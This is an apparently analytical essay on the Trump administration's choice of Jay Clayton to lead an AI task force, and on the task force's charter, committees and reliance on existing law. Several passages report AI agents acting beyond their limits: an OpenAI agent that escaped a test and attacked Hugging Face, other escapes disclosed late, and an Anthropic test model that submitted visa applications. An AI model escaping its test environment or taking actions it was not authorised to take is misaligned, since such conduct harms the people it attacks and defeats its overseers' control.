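Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was a more cautious supporter. In July he and his co-authors wrote that a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC "could be a reasonable answer", provided that no AI company's money influenced the safety standards. They compared evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in 2008. They also warned that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

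Clayton does not appear to have proposed an AI self-regulatory organisation. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) comes closest to suggesting one, mentioning in its summary of Nguyen's later advice to the task force that Clayton "may permit" industry leaders to set one up. AI companies would not need his permission for a purely voluntary body, and they already have one in the Frontier Model Forum. Every major American developer except xAI belongs to it, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security.

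The forum lacks the features that make FINRA effective, which Lawfare lists as legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The accord lacks them too. Fortune noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority covers only the securities business, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before an AI body could compel companies to join. The FINRA idea therefore fits poorly with a policy of no new laws, unless the body stays voluntary and gives up most of FINRA's power.

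Clayton has an unusual combination of experience for overseeing a FINRA for AI. Another Lawfare article argued that the SEC knows more than anyone about supervising bodies like FINRA but lacks the technical experts and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyber or biological attack. As intelligence director, Clayton works with technical experts who have clearances. If Trump, Bessent or Wiles wanted an AI regulator of this kind with access to secrets, few people would have a better résumé. There is no public evidence that any of them made this connection.

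### Can companies police themselves?

Critics of the accord argue that it doesn't change the companies' incentives. Martin wrote that a company will move money and computing power into safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent making models more capable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters report on its prospectus that Martin cites. A company in that position needs to sell better models soon, even if its chief executive wants to slow down. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu reported, and Zuckerberg used the same words.

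Liability after the fact has another weakness when the possible harm is very large. Securities law can compensate investors for a fall in the share price, but it can't undo a serious biological attack. A company can pay no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, and the worst disasters would far exceed it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, said that reducing the risks required regulation and an end to the race between developers as well as "robust legal liability".

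*Financial Crises Teach Us*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute (Steele, 2026), argued that industry bodies have a limited use in governing AI and that public oversight is still necessary. The critics have a good example in the SEC, which from 2004 ran a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Both collapsed in 2008. That September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and admitted that "voluntary regulation does not work". Clayton saw the consequences firsthand, because he worked on the emergency sales of both banks' businesses.

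The administration replies that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Kupor made this argument to Curi. House Speaker Johnson similarly told reporters after the White House lunch that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, according to Duball. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

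This reply is strong against detailed technical rules, since a law that listed particular tests in 2024 would be outdated now. It is much weaker against a law that required the accord's four layers, because the accord doesn't name any tests. Nguyen and his co-authors recommended something similar, advising certification of companies' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a particular model's score on a particular day. If the four layers are flexible enough for the companies to promise, Congress could probably require them.

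Opinions also varied among the accord's supporters. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) said the accord's success would depend on binding enforcement or federal oversight. Clayton might be able to coordinate federal oversight, but he cannot provide binding enforcement from either of his jobs.

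### Did Trump choose him for this?

Trump's remarks give this explanation a little support. On September 19 he said that the criminal justice system could deal with AI's harms, and ten days later he talked about catching wrongdoers. Someone who thinks this way might want a former prosecutor. Clayton was also present on the day of the accord, and within hours of signing it Trump agreed that he would be a good czar. In June, Trump had praised him above all as a respected lawyer.

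But Trump has not publicly mentioned Clayton's years at the SEC as a reason for making him czar. The securities-law theory came from Kupor and other officials, and Curi reported it two days after the appointment. Semafor described a task force that relies on current law only after that. Kupor may have brought the theory from venture capital, or officials may have developed it once they had a former SEC chairman in charge.

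Clayton also cannot use the securities-law tools he knows best. Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chairman, can use them, and he already agreed with the policy. In Atkins (2026), *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he called it "understandable but erroneous" to think that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. If Trump had mainly wanted to police AI companies through securities law, he could have given Atkins a leading role. But Atkins is not among the officials named in news reports as leaders or members of the task force.

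Clayton's record on crypto tokens would also have been an odd reason to choose him. Sacks had been Trump's czar for cryptocurrency as well as AI, and the administration had courted the crypto industry, which remembered Clayton for suing Ripple. As SEC chairman, Clayton had been willing to stretch an old law to cover a new technology, which is not what Sacks or Michael wanted for AI. They may have trusted him to be gentler this time, but more probably nobody was thinking about the Ripple case.

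Bessent and Wiles are the people most likely to have valued Clayton's regulatory experience. Both had dealt with the FINRA plan in July, and Trump listened to both. If one of them suggested Clayton, they may have cited his time at the SEC to Trump. His background would then have mattered to the people around Trump, even if Trump himself mainly wanted a lawyer he liked. But no reporter has found evidence of such a conversation, and almost anyone Trump picked would have had to work without new laws, because Trump had already decided he didn't want any.

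## What the task force did under Clayton, and which explanation it fits

The task force's work since October offers another way to test the four explanations, because three of them come with expectations about policy:

- If Trump chose Clayton for national security reasons, intelligence agencies should lead much of the work, and hackers, spies and China should dominate the agenda.
- If Trump chose him as a compromise, each camp should have charge of something, and the group should put off the questions that divide them.
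- If Trump wanted a regulator who could manage without new laws, the accord and the enforcement of existing laws should come first.

The theory that Trump chose Clayton because he trusts him predicts much less. If it is right, Trump might be happy with any of these policies, and would probably give Clayton more to do.

The expectations also overlap. A system for reporting AI break-ins, for example, helps the government spot threats, helps hold companies to their promises, and gives influence to whichever camp runs it. The most useful actions for comparing the explanations are those that fit one and conflict with another.

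### The charter and its deadline

The task force's charter was written before the group first met. The Wall Street Journal was apparently working from the text on October 3, the day before Trump's announcement. According to Gold, the members formally adopted the charter on October 15. That started a 120-day period ending around February 12, 2027, nearly two weeks later than Clayton had implied in his first interview.

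It is less clear what happens when the 120 days end. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) treated them as the deadline for the group's report. But according to the White House's account of the first meeting, summarised in Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), the group itself was set up for 120 days. If that is right, in February Trump will have to extend the group or find new owners for its projects. Some of those projects, such as a channel for companies to report hacks, are of little use unless somebody stays to receive the reports.

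Clayton has been vague about what the group will publish. On October 20, CNBC asked him about recommendations for developing AI responsibly. He said they would come soon and in stages but declined to commit to a date, according to *美国人工智能事务主管*, Yang's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The charter has something for each camp, since planning for threats suits Bessent and Wiles and preventing overregulation suits Sacks and Michael. The group must also determine the federal government's responsibility for AI, according to the Wall Street Journal passage that Political Wire reproduced. The camps had been arguing about more or less that question since the spring, so the charter postpones the argument. That fits the compromise explanation. But Trump's June order, issued months before anyone proposed Clayton, also combined security measures with a rejection of burdensome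 rules, so the combination may just be the administration's usual way of writing about AI.

### The warning to AI companies

In the week of the task force's first meeting, Clayton, Ferguson, Kupor and Michael warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They were responding to an incident in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

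Judging by the wording, the officials cared at least as much about when they heard of the incident and how the company responded as about what the model did. They had some reason to be impatient with the industry. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them (Constantin 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

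The warning had little legal force. No general federal law appears to require a developer to tell the government that one of its models has misbehaved. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but to the state, not to Washington. A company that ignored the task force would therefore be more likely to anger the government than to be fined for reporting late. After what Commerce did to Anthropic in June, companies are likely to take that risk seriously.

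The warning fits the regulation explanation better than the others. The officials objected more to companies staying silent about a failure than to the failure itself, as Clayton's SEC had with Yahoo. An intelligence chief worried mainly about China would have had less reason to make this his first message to American companies. But four people signed the warning, and Ferguson, who was already investigating AI agents that had escaped from tests, could have written all of it.

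### How the leaders divided the work

The outside advisers whom the task force asked for a report on AI risk are the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Gold lists the report's three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- model control and accountability

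The third subject, whether developers can control their models, is surprising. It is close to the question that Amodei and other advocates of a slowdown had been raising, and Trump had dismissed the more extreme version of that question as a hoax. Within two weeks of its creation, his task force nevertheless asked for a study of the subject.

Clayton told CNBC the next day that Sacks would lead a risk study, according to Reuters. This is presumably the PCAST report, since Trump made Sacks a co-chair of the council in 2025. Choosing Sacks makes more sense if the aim is a report that both camps will accept than if the aim is to regulate AI. His allies would find it hard to dismiss a serious risk that he had confirmed. But if he found little to worry about, Bessent and Wiles might suspect that he had made up his mind beforehand.

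The leaders shared out the rest of the work as follows:

| Work | Leader |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the White House accord | Clayton, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, Pentagon |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, Office of Personnel Management |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, Federal Trade Commission |

Michael's committee has the most concrete task. The White House said he would review and develop ways for AI companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. This is security work, but a Pentagon official is in charge of it, not an intelligence agency. Anthropic would also have to report its failures to Michael, an old adversary, and it might disclose more to a neutral office.

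Kupor's assignment looks stranger, because he heads the government's personnel office, which has no obvious connection to power grids or banks. He had, however, already planned to consult some of the industries concerned. The choice makes some sense if the committee is mainly meant to talk to companies, but much less if it is meant to defend them against foreign hackers.

Clayton kept responsibility for the accord himself, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the regulation explanation. As intelligence director, he could easily have taken the reporting system or the infrastructure committee. Instead he took charge of making AI companies carry out their promises about controls and audits, the kind of work he had known for most of his career. He told CNBC that the group had set out a path for implementing the accord and staying "in dialogue with the frontier labs".

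There are more ordinary explanations. The chair might have taken the accord because it mattered most to the president. Cairncross's presence also connects the working group to security. Clayton may have become the working group's only leader when he took over Cairncross's post in November.

The task force had no committee on jobs. Clayton said that AI's effects on workers and the economy would be reported to the Labor Department. That may be the right place for them, but the arrangement also leaves the people running the task force less directly involved with one of the public's main worries about AI.

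According to Stan, Bloomberg reported, citing a White House account, that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. This fits the regulation explanation, but anyone would have expected it after Trump's remarks in September. A first meeting that sets up committees also seldom gets as far as drafting bills.

### Enforcement without the SEC

Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies, according to Reuters. In the comments Reuters listed, he did not mention the SEC, which he used to run. Ten days earlier, Curi had reported that Kupor and other officials thought Trump wanted Clayton for his knowledge of securities law. The omission fits that theory poorly but does not rule it out, since the Justice Department can prosecute securities fraud, though Clayton was evidently concerned with more than protecting investors.

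The FTC route would close one of the gaps in the securities theory. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the commission has long treated a broken public promise as deceptive if it would mislead customers about something that matters to them. If an AI company told its customers that independent auditors check its safety controls, and then quietly stopped hiring auditors, the FTC could bring a case even if the company were private and no shareholder had lost money.

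The FTC has its own weaknesses. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It must first obtain an order against further deception, which often lasts twenty years, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it in 2019, seven years later, which is a long time in AI. The FTC would also have to show that the company had promised something, and the company could use the accord's vague wording to argue that it hadn't.

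The Justice Department would struggle to prosecute a company whose AI agent escaped from a test and broke into computers without being told to. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is aimed at people who break in intentionally, and it would be hard to prove that anyone at the company meant it to happen. Prosecutors would have a better case against an executive who lied to investigators afterwards, or against a criminal who told the agent to attack.

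So existing law is better suited to punishing deceit and deliberate misuse than accidents. That may be why the task force puts so much weight on prompt reporting, since a company that reports an incident gives the government a statement to check for lies. The committees broadly support Gold's description of a group that relies on current law. But Ferguson, the lawyer in charge of that work, already had his agency's powers and would have had them under any chair.

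### The November meeting and the missing agency

The task force met again on November 12 to discuss AI-powered cyberattacks, according to an administration spokesperson's account in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Constantin writes that Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity. In October the White House had talked of protocols and mechanisms. "National standards" sounds more ambitious, but standards can be voluntary, and nothing in the account suggests that these would be compulsory.

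The members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. A bank that reports a breach may face lawsuits from customers and questions from regulators, so its lawyers have reason to advise against reporting it. If the bank stays silent, the government learns late, or never, that the same AI agent is attacking other banks.

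This was a gentler approach than the one the leaders had taken to AI companies in October. Treating the victims of an attack more kindly than the company whose model carried it out is fair. But AI developers have the same reason to keep quiet, and it may be stronger for them because the group that wants their early warnings includes the chairman of the FTC. For Michael's system to work, he and Ferguson will have to decide whether companies get any credit for reporting promptly. Prosecutors often make such bargains, and Clayton must have seen many in Manhattan.

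Protecting companies that report would test the policy of no new laws. Federal agencies can promise not to bring cases against them, but only a statute can reliably stop customers from suing. One such statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is due to expire in December 2026. It lets businesses exchange information about threats with each other and with the government, and shields their defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. The task force therefore needs Congress at least to renew this law, even if it seeks no further legislation.

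Another law gives operators some of the protection that the task force discussed. In 2022 Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law limits how those reports can be used in lawsuits and by regulators. An obvious step would be for CISA to build on this system.

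But CISA is not on the task force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported its absence the day after Trump's announcement, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that it was still missing four weeks later. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The White House may have thought that the depleted agency had little to offer. Even so, the omission is hard to explain if Trump set up the task force mainly to defend the country's computers.

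Clayton's appointment as acting national cyber director may have been a partial remedy, because it gave him a formal reason to involve CISA. The appointment would also be expected if Trump chose Clayton because he trusted him.

### How far intelligence leads the policy

The table compares the main actions with the four explanations. "Strong" means the explanation gives reason to expect the action, and "weak" means the explanation would fit almost as well if the action had not happened.

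| Action | Trust | Security | Compromise | Regulation without new laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter covering both threats and overregulation | Weak | Some | Strong | Some |
| Warning about late notification | Weak | Some | Weak | Strong |
| PCAST risk report under Sacks | Weak | Some | Strong | Weak |
| Accord working group under Clayton | Some | Some | Weak | Strong |
| Incident reporting under Michael | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some |
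| Infrastructure committee under Kupor | Weak | Some | Some | Weak |
| Law enforcement committee under Ferguson | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Workforce effects sent to the Labor Department | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| November talks on AI-powered cyberattacks | Weak | Strong | Weak | Some |

Some of these ratings are debatable, and adding them up would make them seem more precise than they are. The ratings in the security column depend heavily on whether they are based on the subjects or on the people in charge of them.

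Security was the most common subject of the task force's work. It was the focus of two of the PCAST report's three topics, Michael's reporting system, Kupor's committee and, as the spokesperson described it, the entire November meeting. Only the accord, Ferguson's committee and the referral to the Labor Department were mainly legal or economic, and even the accord includes a good deal about cyberattacks.

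The policy is hardly intelligence-led, judging by the task force's leadership. Clayton is the only intelligence official among the four leaders, and the project he took for himself concerns corporate controls. The threats on the agenda also differ from an intelligence agency's usual ones, since much of the work deals with accidents and misconduct at American companies, where the DNI has no authority, and less of it with what China is building. The director of the NSA is not among the task force's reported leaders or members, despite the agency's part in the June order.

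Trump's announcement also described a broader role for the task force, which was to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups, as quoted by Geller. Fortune also mentions consumers and religious organisations. None of the committees focuses mainly on either group, though Ferguson's agency exists partly to protect consumers. The task force may still consult these groups before February, or the promise to do so may have been mostly a courtesy.

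The public record probably understates the intelligence agencies' part, because they do much of their work in secret. A White House readout would not mention a classified briefing on Chinese models, for example. The agencies could be supplying much of the information behind the policy even if other departments carry it out. The task force's visible work so far reflects a concern with security, but it does not show that the intelligence agencies are in charge.

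### Why the chair's later work reveals little about his selection

Almost everything known about the meetings comes from Clayton's television interviews or White House statements, and both Clayton and the White House had reasons to present the group as busy and united, which makes the task force hard to judge. All of its work also came after Trump chose Clayton, which is a more basic problem for judging Trump's motives.

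The task force's agenda was partly a response to events Clayton did not control, including the incident with Anthropic's test model and the attack on Hugging Face that happened before he became czar. Bessent would have faced the same incidents if he had taken the job. He would probably have commissioned a report, asked for earlier warnings and tried to do something with the accord, because those were the obvious next steps. He might well have given Michael and Ferguson the same committees.

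Such actions can prove little about why the task force was created. If a task force created for security reasons had a 90% chance of setting up an incident-reporting system, and one created as a compromise had an 80% chance, someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should favour security by only about 53% to 47% after learning that the system was set up. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are probably not much further apart for most of the actions in the table. Ten more such actions would add little if they all followed from the same few incidents.

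Clayton also shaped the task force after he got the job. A former SEC chairman will tend to notice late disclosure and weak audits whatever the president hired him for, and an economist in the same role might have paid more attention to employment. His decision to lead the accord working group may therefore reflect his own background rather than Trump's reasons for choosing him.

Evidence from around October 4 deserves more weight than later evidence, and the charter is the only part of the task force's record that dates from then. The White House had settled the task force's main aims by the time Trump announced the chair, and those aims required someone who could talk about danger without demanding new rules, as Clayton had on CNBC. But Clayton could have helped write the charter after Trump privately picked him, in which case it shows what the two men agreed on, not why Trump wanted him.
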